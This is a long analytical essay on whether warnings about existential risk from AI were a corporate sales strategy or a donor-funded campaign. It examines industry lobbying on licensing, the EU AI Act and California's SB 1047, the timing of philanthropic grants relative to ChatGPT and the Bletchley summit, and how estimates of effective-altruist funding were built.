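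The most developed version of the sales-pitch account is *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published in April 2026 by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated decision-making. It begins in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Other industries copied them, and even nuclear power companies played down the catastrophes their reactors might cause. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead exaggerate a future danger so that present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small and only the makers of AI seem able to control it. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had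 agreed to in the United States.

The speech is good evidence that the warning came with the companies' preferred remedy. Much of Kayser-Bril's other evidence is weaker. He says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the statement, but they signed one that a nonprofit had organised, which matters in an argument about who created the fear. He also says that official documents from before 2023, including American ones from 2016, never listed the collapse of society among the risks. The Obama White House's main report on AI that year did mention human extinction, as the worst outcome in a dystopian vision, but concluded that such concerns should have little effect on current policy. Officials therefore already knew of the idea, and something later changed their minds about how urgent it was.

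The distraction also didn't work very well in Europe. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act within months, but the version negotiators agreed on that December kept its rules on discrimination and added binding duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission did not propose its main package of delays and exemptions until November 2025. Kayser-Bril also says the companies probably didn't plan the strategy together in advance, but noticed that the story worked and carried on with it, which would mean they exploited a fear that others had started.

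Lennard (2026) wrote *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* for The Intercept after Altman, Amodei and Musk had called for a slowdown. She says it would waste time to speculate about what they believe. Whatever their beliefs, she argues, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid discussing harms already known, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. This argument is hard to refute because it claims so little. A warning can be both convenient and true, as it was when DuPont belatedly supported protecting the ozone layer. Lennard also mentions that AI stocks fell during the alarm, which does not fit well with the idea that it was a sales pitch.

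Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in the British magazine Prospect, thinks the industry has told its story of dangerous genius so successfully that its leaders now believe it. If so, they are no longer deceiving anyone in the ordinary sense. Other writers on the left have moved towards accepting the warnings. On the day Lennard's article appeared, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in the socialist magazine Current Affairs, accepts that AI could cause many kinds of catastrophe and asks why private companies should have such power.

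Josh Marshall, the founder of the liberal news site Talking Points Memo, distrusts nearly everyone involved. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, posted there in October 2026, he observed that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, who give priority to the far future, were everywhere both in the AI companies and among those warning about them. A friend replied that a risk can be real even if the people who believe in it are strange, and sent him a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the American military. In a second post, *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, Marshall called the report's proposals for public control of AI sensible. But its citations led overwhelmingly back to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others whose judgement he doesn't trust. He agreed that the risks might be real and admitted that he didn't know who the reliable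 narrators were.

His complaint about the citations is fair, since ten papers that depend on one another are not ten independent pieces of evidence. But the objection is weaker because Hinton and Bengio, who were outside the circle and became famous for building neural networks, reached similar conclusions. An official who distrusts philosophers could have listened to them instead.

### Warnings older than the products

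The dates count against any account in which companies invented the fear to sell AI. Altman wrote the sentence that Blumenthal later read out in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed. In October 2013, Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky, in a conversation whose record runs to 62 pages. By Alexander's account, Amodei had no job in technology at the time. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race in which companies neglected safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent such a race. Hedley remembers OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asking how the company would raise more money and win.

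Alexander shares these people's concern about AI, so a critic's account is useful here. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, sees no reason to expect superintelligence soon and thinks the movement's politics are hopeless. But he reverses the marketing story, arguing that the warnings came before the companies and inspired people to build them. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed a letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference in 2015 and helped found OpenAI months later. Landau-Taylor argues that the believers persuaded ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and would be enormously powerful, and that some of those people decided to make it.

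The companies with the most money at stake did little to promote fear of AI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos thought them overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that nearly everyone uses to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. If fear were the best way to sell AI, these executives would have had good reason to encourage it.

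Someone who sincerely believed a warning at 28 may also find it useful at 38, so early sincerity is a limited defence. Altman's emphasis changed with his company's fortunes. Just before the board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and a blog post he published in September 2024 doesn't mention extinction. His views on the evidence may have changed. But the pattern suggests that he found the fear less useful as OpenAI grew richer and regulation came closer, which is roughly the reverse of what Merchant's theory predicts. It fits the more modest suspicion that he talked about danger only while doing so helped OpenAI look important.

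### Who would gain from a licence

In May 2023, Altman asked for a federal agency that would issue AI licences and could revoke them. Critics on the left and right cited his request as evidence that warnings about AI risk served the companies' own interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a prominent critic of biased algorithms, said that licences would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, agreed in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*. It argued that Altman could easily ask for licences because he already had billions of dollars behind him, whereas a small startup would have a reason to stay below the size at which the rules applied.

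A month before Altman suggested licensing that spring, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, had published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), which included licences for large computing clusters and for developing the most advanced models. *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a copy of the list on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, noted that he wasn't speaking officially for his employer. The list is better evidence of donors' influence on the policy options than of any company's scheme. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice later backed a tiered version of licensing, similar to a plan by Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley.

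Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that such rules would burden only the largest firms. He and Raji could both be right. A company training small models would not be burdened by a rule with a high threshold, but it would need a government licence once it tried to build a model that could compete with OpenAI. How much that matters depends on how hard the licence is to get compared with raising the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train such a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed one possible remedy, which is to regulate companies by their size or spending on AI. Dean Ball then went to work in Trump's White House, so interest in rules for large developers alone does not prove loyalty to EA.

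OpenAI's own statements contain some evidence for both accounts. Six days after the hearing, the company said that models below a high threshold should be exempt from licences and audits. In the same statement, quoted in the collection *AI labs’ statements on governance*, it asked for "some degree of coordination among the leading development efforts". Andreessen would call that a cartel, and it might raise antitrust questions.

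The other companies didn't all agree with Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, supported licences, but IBM's witness at the same May hearing preferred rules for particular uses of AI and no new agency. Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the two companies that Raji expected to benefit, opposed licensing, though he too gave grave warnings about AI. The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* opens with him comparing the need for global coordination on AI to the Baruch Plan, the failed attempt in 1946 to put atomic weapons under United Nations control. A bootlegger would normally combine such warnings with a request for a rule that shuts out competitors, and licensing was the most obvious rule of that sort.

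### What the companies asked for

The left and right versions of the interest claim lead to opposite predictions about lobbying. If the companies spread fear to block competitors, they should have wanted strict, binding rules. If they spread it to distract regulators, they should have praised regulation in general and resisted it in practice.

OpenAI's conduct in Brussels fits the second prediction. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) obtained records of the company's contacts with the European Commission. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a label that would have required transparency and human oversight. OpenAI also objected to an amendment that would have applied the label to systems producing text or images people might take for human work, and asked for exemptions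 in education and employment. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. By then Altman was touring world capitals to call for global regulation. He had also told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the E.U.'s rules, but soon withdrew the remark.

This case suits Merchant's successors almost perfectly, because the rules OpenAI resisted dealt largely with the present harms that critics say talk of doom conceals. But OpenAI sent its paper two months before it released ChatGPT, when few politicians were thinking about extinction. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, as had Meta, which lobbied in 2022 and 2023 against strict duties for general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). The institute is a party to these disputes,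 but Meta's opposition was publicly known. Since Meta reached the same position without frightening anyone, the lobbying can be explained without a theory about fear.

The alarm may also have hurt the companies' preferred remedy, voluntary regulation. According to Crowell & Moring, Blumenthal told the July hearing that the White House's voluntary commitments, then four days old, were unspecific and unenforceable. He wanted licences, audits and legal limits on the use of AI in elections and nuclear warfare.

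A clearer test came in 2024 with California's SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. If big companies want expensive rules to hold back small ones, they should have welcomed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Musk endorsed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and got many of them, then wrote to the governor that it was not certain, but that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), which favours strong regulation, quotes the letter and suggests that many people read it as more supportive than it was.

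The successor bill, SB 53, mainly required disclosure. It dropped the liability provision, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. OpenAI still opposed it in 2025. Trade groups with ties to Google asked New York's governor to veto a similar bill, the RAISE Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025). The industry also spent heavily on elections. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns, with $100 million in backing. By then, the venture capitalist who had called the big laboratories bootleggers was campaigning alongside Brockman through one of these super PACs, Leading the Future, which opposes AI laws.

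What companies say in private is harder to establish. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* reports an impression that they are even more hostile to regulation in private than in public, but offers no document comparable to OpenAI's European paper. If the impression is right, it counts against the idea that the companies were secretly working for strict rules.

Anthropic is the hardest company to classify. It supported SB 53, but it said the law would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed, so complying would require little change. The company has also been less consistent than it now suggests. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists the RAISE Act among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass, yet Clark criticised the bill in 2025. Anthropic may have changed its mind as the bill changed.

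Amodei says he asked for so little in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have produced useless paperwork and missed the real risks. That is a respectable argument about regulation, and one Thierer might have made, but it also suited a company that was racing to build the same technology. In June 2026 Amodei asked for much more, including compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. That month the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's models offline, as Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) recounts. Amodei wanted the new power limited to four named risks and protected against political favouritism, so the law he proposed could have blocked an Anthropic product launch while also shielding the company from orders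 like the one it had just received.

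## Which came first, the money or the models?

The money claim depends more on dates than on what companies asked of legislators, which bears mainly on the interest claim. If donors spent years preparing the alarm, as Weiss-Blatt and Sacks believe, events should have followed a different order than if officials reacted to new models. Enough dated grants, letters and announcements survive to compare the two accounts.

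### What each account predicts

If donors' money was enough to draw official attention to AI risk, that attention should have risen as spending rose, perhaps a year or two later, once new researchers and advisers had settled into their jobs. A sudden loss of money should have slowed the rise. If the models were enough, governments should have turned to AI risk soon after ChatGPT's release, even where no donor had paid anyone to prepare them, and they should have worried about much the same dangers everywhere.

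A third possibility is that donors prepared people and ideas, and officials then had a reason to listen once the models appeared. This is harder to test because it fits almost any sequence in which the money and the models both came before officials took up AI risk. It does imply that governments with ready access to these people as advisers would respond differently from governments without it.

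### Seven years of grants

Open Philanthropy began with a brief study, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and made its first grant in the area in 2015, to the Future of Life Institute. On 6 May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) that the subject would be a major priority that year. He was interested in "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, but thought it could easily be more than a century away. He also said the risks he had in mind did not apply to the AI systems of the day.

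Karnofsky made his full case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the essay counts against the idea that the plan was to frighten the public. He warned that drawing attention to the danger could lead to inaccurate press coverage, and so to "premature and/or counterproductive regulation". He thought such publicity had already distorted some coverage. He wanted to support researchers and institutions gradually, for a future in which their work might matter.

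More than four years later, Open Philanthropy still did not know what it wanted governments to do. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written while Biden was president-elect, asks whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. It says the organisation had no concrete list of policy goals, but it lists 37 grants made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, one from 2015 and 17 from 2020. Muehlhauser's 12 policy ideas did not appear until April 2023, a month after GPT-4.

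Estimates of annual spending cover different sets of donors, so only large changes are meaningful. Most of the estimates below come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases written for people seeking funding.

| Year | Donors' spending on risks from advanced AI | Government action on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes the subject a priority | The Obama White House says that fears about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy |
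| 2017 | About $9 million in total | Britain's industrial strategy presents AI as a source of growth |
| 2019 | About $40 million from EA donors | Trump orders federal agencies to promote American leadership in AI |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy adds $42 million to its earlier support for a Georgetown University think tank | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 2022 | At least $70 million from Open Philanthropy and about $32 million from FTX's Future Fund | The White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the US restricts sales of advanced chips to China |
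| 2023 | About $46 million from Open Philanthropy and $30 million from Tallinn's main fund | The US and UK governments take up catastrophic risk |

*Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants, found that the yearly total rose by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021, after inflation. But the totals varied too much for the trend to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Donors sometimes record a five-year grant entirely in the year they make it, which causes large swings in yearly totals.

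Still, spending roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2019, and neither government showed much interest in catastrophic risk for another three years. They were focused on other AI issues, such as growth, discrimination and competition with China. Britain's national AI strategy of September 2021 was a partial exception. It included a sentence saying the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. That sentence cost the Treasury nothing, but it apparently reflected the influence of people in Oxford and Cambridge who had been raising the risk.

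A critic can reasonably answer that influence takes time, and that a think tank founded in 2019 could hardly transform Washington by 2020. But that doesn't explain why the turn came in 2023 rather than in 2021 or 2026.

The early years are also hard to explain if the models alone caused the 2023 reaction. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and in 2020 it released GPT-3, which impressed many specialists. Neither model caused a comparable reaction. But GPT-3 was mainly a tool for programmers, whereas anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT. If the models changed governments' positions, they seem to have done so only once officials could try them at home.

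### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

Events moved much faster after November 2022.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 November 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 30 November | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 16 February 2023 | The New York Times prints a columnist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot |
| 13 March | Britain announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots |
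| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause |
| 13 April | Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announces an effort to write AI legislation |
| 24 April | Britain gives its taskforce £100 million |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 4 May | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House |
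| 16 May | Sam Altman testifies to the Senate |
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Britain announces that it will host a summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, becomes chair of the British taskforce |
| 21 July | The White House announces voluntary promises from seven AI companies |
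| 13 September | Senators hold the first of nine AI Insight Forums |
| 30 October | Biden signs his executive order |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |

Some politicians reacted before either open letter appeared. In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a degree in computer science, wrote in The New York Times that AI "freaks me out" and called for a federal agency to regulate it. That week he introduced a ChatGPT-written resolution asking the House to examine AI. The British taskforce also predated the letters. Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce set to drive generative AI safety and opportunities* mentions that it was part of a review of defence and foreign policy, which the government published the day before GPT-4 came out. Ministers were therefore responding to ChatGPT and its rivals, and to the prospect of Britain falling behind.

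Campaigners were reacting to ChatGPT too. Weiss-Blatt writes that after "the ChatGPT moment", Tristan Harris approached the producers of the documentary she reviewed, and that they chose AI as their next subject after watching his talk. This is evidence of his influence on the film, as she says, but Harris was himself responding to ChatGPT's release.

### The two letters

The pause letter, organised by Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, appeared eight days after GPT-4. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) explained that it wanted a six-month halt only to the training of models larger than GPT-4. Other research could continue, and so could the use of AI systems already on the market. Some early signatures were forged, including Xi Jinping's, but the real signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell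 and Elon Musk.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but the companies carried on. Six months after its publication, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop them, and blamed a "race to the bottom".

The institute's letter had more effect on politicians. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published their own letter. They disagreed with some of the institute's more alarmist statements but accepted its main point, that powerful AI needed political attention, and they asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen to convene a world summit. This is direct evidence that a donor-funded group influenced legislators. It is also evidence that the models mattered, since the institute's letter depended on GPT-4 for its subject.

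The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May had 22 words and proposed no policy. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a one-sentence statement. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept it short so that people who disagreed about remedies could all sign. He said that many researchers had been worried in private. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024), Open Philanthropy lists the statement among the year's successes to which its money had contributed.

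The statement came too late to have started governments' turn to AI risk. Harris had already met the chief executives, the Senate had already questioned Altman, and six days earlier Sunak's office had said that he and the heads of three AI companies discussed risks including "existential threats". But the statement may have led the British government to act sooner. The next day, Sunak said that reports comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war would worry people, and assured them that the government was looking at the matter carefully. Britain announced the summit a week later.

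### How the British taskforce changed its purpose

The models-only account has the most trouble explaining what happened in London between April and June. When ministers announced the £100 million, the plan was mainly for the UK to have its own models, though they had to be safe. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* described a body responsible for "accelerating the UK's capability" in models like ChatGPT. The law firm Akin Gump gave its clients a similar account in *The United Kingdom Announces That It Will Devote £100 Million to a* (2023), saying the taskforce would help develop safe and reliable models to rival ChatGPT, build "sovereign" national capabilities and start trials in public services within six months.

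Eight weeks later, the UK government put more emphasis on safety. In its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth said he was honoured to lead the work ahead of the first global summit on AI safety. Sunak still promised economic growth, but added that "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to develop AI safely. The taskforce went on to test models for dangerous abilities and became the AI Safety Institute in November.

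OpenAI released nothing comparable to GPT-4 in those eight weeks, so a new model can't explain the change, but several other factors might. Hinton resigned, the heads of three laboratories visited Downing Street, and the extinction statement made the front pages. In April, Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Ministers also had advisers, some with ties to donors. The dates don't establish whether those advisers were decisive or merely agreed with Hinton, a Turing Award winner who was widely seen on television.

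At least one influence on Biden's thinking is unexpected under either account. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, recalled that at Camp David that year the president watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and that it gave him more to worry about.

### The year the money fell

The collapse of FTX is the closest thing to an experiment on this question. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had given about $32 million to AI safety by August. Open Philanthropy had expected it to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars for AI and other catastrophic risks, but the fund was gone by the end of November. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put the loss at several hundred million dollars a year that people in the movement had been expecting. The scandal also made EA an embarrassing connection in Washington, where Bankman-Fried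 had been a large political donor.

Open Philanthropy had also lost about half of its available assets during 2022, largely because Moskovitz owned so much stock in Meta, Facebook's parent company. In November Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for AI risk and related causes. Karnofsky explained at the end of January, in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, that the pause had ended about a month earlier but that the standard for grants was now much higher. Only about 55% of the money granted for such causes in the previous 18 months would have met it. On 8 March, six days before GPT-4 came out, Karnofsky went on leave to work on AI safety standards himself, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

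The biggest donor was short of money and changing its leadership just as governments became interested. Its AI grants fell from at least $70 million in 2022 to about $46 million in 2023. Berger confirms that its overall grants for catastrophic risks had not yet increased much that year, and that most of the expansion was in staff. If attention followed current spending, AI risk should have received little attention in 2023.

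The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is a serious problem for the simple claim that money drove the risk agenda, but less so for a version based on accumulated spending. The FTX Future Fund was only nine months old, so its collapse ended more planned projects than existing institutions. It could not undo seven years of hiring, and grants from earlier years were still paying salaries. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in the month FTX failed, and the Future of Life Institute had a cryptocurrency donation from 2021, nominally worth $665 million.

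Some of the money also came after the models. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an autumn 2023 investigation, reports that Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million for research on AI risks in April and $10 million for biosecurity in May, both after GPT-4's release. The grants could have affected Biden's order in October, but they can't explain why the White House was already meeting chief executives on 4 May.

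Berger writes that rapid progress in the models had led him to expect more transformative effects from AI, and that the new laws and safety institutes made the problem look more tractable. Both were reasons to spend more. A later estimate in the same funding overview put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2024 at $63.6 million and the total from all the funders it counted at $111.2 million. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, an appeal to donors, argued that funding had still not kept pace with the field since ChatGPT. Fundraisers have every reason to say money is short, but the claim is consistent with the other figures. Britain's £100 million, about $125 million at the time, was more than Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund gave to AI safety in all of 2023.

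### Governments without the network

Other governments also reacted to ChatGPT within months, and they did not need American philanthropists to prompt them. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. On 11 April China published draft rules that would have required generative AI output to reflect "core socialist values".

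But Italy was worried about privacy and China about political control, rather than extinction. This is what one would expect if the models determined when governments acted, while local institutions and advisers influenced what they feared. This evidence is only suggestive, because a privacy regulator will look for privacy violations whoever advises it, and China did sign the Bletchley declaration in November.

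The European Union is a better comparison because the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal sorted AI systems by their uses and put the strictest duties on those used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. This shows that a large government could decide to regulate AI without a famous chatbot to prompt it and without much thought of losing control of AI.

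The original proposal for the EU AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models. Member states began drafting some in late 2021 and agreed on a version six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, too soon for the chatbot to have been the reason. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying for such rules, and OpenAI was already resisting stricter treatment of GPT-3 in September 2022. So campaigners and officials had prepared at least part of the change before ChatGPT came out.

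The new models then made the subject much more prominent. The European Parliament added duties for foundation models to its version of the law in June 2023. The agreement reached that December added further duties for models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Even so, catastrophic risk became one chapter of a law mostly about other things, whereas it was the reason the British government held a summit.

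### Prepared people and an unexpected occasion

Open Philanthropy had described this combination of preparation and luck before it happened. Its 2020 account of its governance grants begins in 1991, at the end of the Soviet Union, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations were funding experts to study what would become of some 27,000 Soviet nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for the experts, who included the future defence secretary Ash Carter, to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said their report had an "astounding effect". Carter stayed after the meeting to help draft a bill, and the programme it created dismantled more than 7,600 warheads.

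A standard description of such episodes in political science comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon argued that advocates keep their proposals ready, sometimes for years, until an event opens a "policy window". They can seldom open the window themselves, and it closes quickly. Carnegie did not cause the Soviet Union to break up, but its funding meant that a report was ready when that happened.

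Berger gives almost the same account of 2023. He says the extent of public interest surprised Open Philanthropy, but the technical progress did not. Its grantees were "well-prepared" for the debate because they had worked on the subject for years. He thinks that without Open Philanthropy's efforts, fewer people with AI experience would have been available to help, and "policymakers would have been slower to act".

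This supports a good deal of the critics' case. The largest donor believes that its money affected how quickly governments moved, and it had chosen, without any public vote, which kind of expert would be available when they did. If donors had spent the same sums on preparing labour economists or privacy lawyers, officials looking for help in the spring of 2023 might have formed different priorities. Berger had some reason to overstate his organisation's influence, since he was reporting on its achievements, but critics who quote him have the same incentive.

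It concedes at least as much to the defenders. Donors had money, experts and arguments for seven years but got no summit or executive order until the technology changed in the winter of 2022. "Slower to act" is also a much weaker claim than "would not have acted". A six-month delay might have meant no Bletchley summit in 2023, whereas a six-week one would hardly have mattered, and Berger doesn't say which he has in mind.

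The combined explanation fits the dates best, though its two causes are not entirely separate. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 to support safety work, so a donor worried about AI helped fund the company whose chatbot later alarmed governments. But by autumn 2023, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, more than 400 times as much.

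## How much money there was, and how the totals are built

In December 2023 Weiss-Blatt estimated that EA donors had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. A year later her figure was $1.6 billion, and in October 2026 her newsletter put the total at $2.879 billion. Other people cite these sums as the cost of the panic. When Sacks cited her research in November 2025, Fortune (2025) gave her total as more than $1 billion. Donors gave more over this period, but changes in what she counts explain a good deal of the almost sixfold increase in her estimate.

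### From half a billion to $2.9 billion

Weiss-Blatt built the first estimate, which Techdirt published, mainly from the public grant lists of Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from members of the EA movement. The estimate left out the largest gift in the field. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, which the institute converted into $665 million with help from Bankman-Fried's companies.

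Weiss-Blatt's notes show how the total rose to $1.6 billion. In a post saved in *Test Information Space*, a public collection of bookmarks, she said a later count had reached $883 million, which still excluded the Shiba Inu gift. An endnote in Techdirt's *2024*, her review of that year, adds the gift and raises Open Philanthropy's share from $735 million to $780 million, bringing the total to about $1.59 billion. Roughly three-fifths of the increase since December 2023 was therefore a single gift that the institute had received in 2021. Most of the remaining $428 million probably came from counting more kinds of grant rather than from new grants, because the main donors gave only about $111 million to AI safety in 2024.

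Weiss-Blatt's $780 million covers Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, its programme on global catastrophic risks in general, and a third that recruits and trains people to work on such risks. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI models to check its entries, puts the organisation's spending on AI safety since 2014 at $336 million, out of more than $4 billion for all causes. Neither figure is simply wrong. A donor who pays for student groups and careers advice expects some of the students to work on AI, so a critic has good reason to count that money. But other students go on to work on pandemics, and the grant records don't show how much was spent on each group.

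The October 2026 total has five parts.

| Funder | Amount | What matters for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $2.034 billion | Over $1 billion is planned spending for 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute and linked bodies | $486.2 million | Some entries are transfers within the network |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $216 million | About $30 million dates from 2023 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $112.4 million | About $30 million dates from 2025 |
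| Schmidt Sciences | $30 million | The foundation dates from 2024 |

Weiss-Blatt's total includes money that Coefficient Giving planned to spend in 2026, which can't have influenced anyone in 2023. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, cites a May 2026 hiring notice in which the organisation said it expected to make grants "in the neighborhood of $1 billion" that year. Without the planned spending, the total falls below $1.9 billion and Coefficient Giving's share falls to about $1 billion, which is believable given the $780 million she had counted at the end of 2024. The lower total still includes everything donors gave in 2024 and 2025.

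The figure for the Future of Life Institute is about $179 million lower than the gift Weiss-Blatt had counted two years earlier, although her overall total had grown by 80%. The institute has created related bodies, including the Future of Life Foundation, which aims to help start three to five new organisations a year. A transfer between two bodies doesn't give the network any more money to spend. If the second body then grants that money to someone else, a list that includes both payments counts it twice.

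The smaller entries fit poorly with the idea of a campaign by effective altruists. Macroscopic Ventures was an early investor in Anthropic, and according to EA Forum part of its work is on improving the welfare of AI systems, which seems unlikely to frighten voters. Schmidt Sciences belongs to Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife, Wendy, whom few people would call effective altruists. But the list has no entry for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits with directing $198 million to reducing AI risk. Leaving it out could make the total too low, though Longview handles other people's money, so including it might count some gifts twice.

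### What donors had paid by the end of 2023

Only money that had arrived by the time governments acted can support the money claim. The totals again vary with the definition used, and all are approximate.

| What is counted | By the end of 2022 | By the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety | $230–240 million | $270–290 million |
| Grants from several EA donors, on Weiss-Blatt's first count | $420 million | $500 million |
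| The Shiba Inu gift, as received | $665 million | $665 million |

The estimates for Open Philanthropy come from subtracting yearly grants from the $336 million total, on the assumption that the total runs to the end of 2024. The grants were roughly $46 million in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, and between $50 million and $64 million in 2024. The estimate for several donors at the end of 2022 is Weiss-Blatt's half a billion minus the roughly $76 million that Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund gave in 2023. Her wider definition might raise the figure for the end of 2023 to about $770 million. The Shiba Inu money was income that the institute could spend over many years, so adding all of it to other donors' grants would overstate how much had been spent on AI risk by then.

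So donors had paid several hundred million dollars before the Bletchley summit. That is a lot for a small field, and it rules out any account in which unfunded volunteers drew attention to AI risk. It is harder to establish what the money bought. Open Philanthropy records the recipient, amount and date of each grant, but puts very different work under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". In 2025 that heading covered $441,613 for the Centre for the Governance of AI to develop its field, $100,000 for a course at Berkeley on attacking AI models to find their weaknesses, and $4.1 million for Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, to spend on any of its work.

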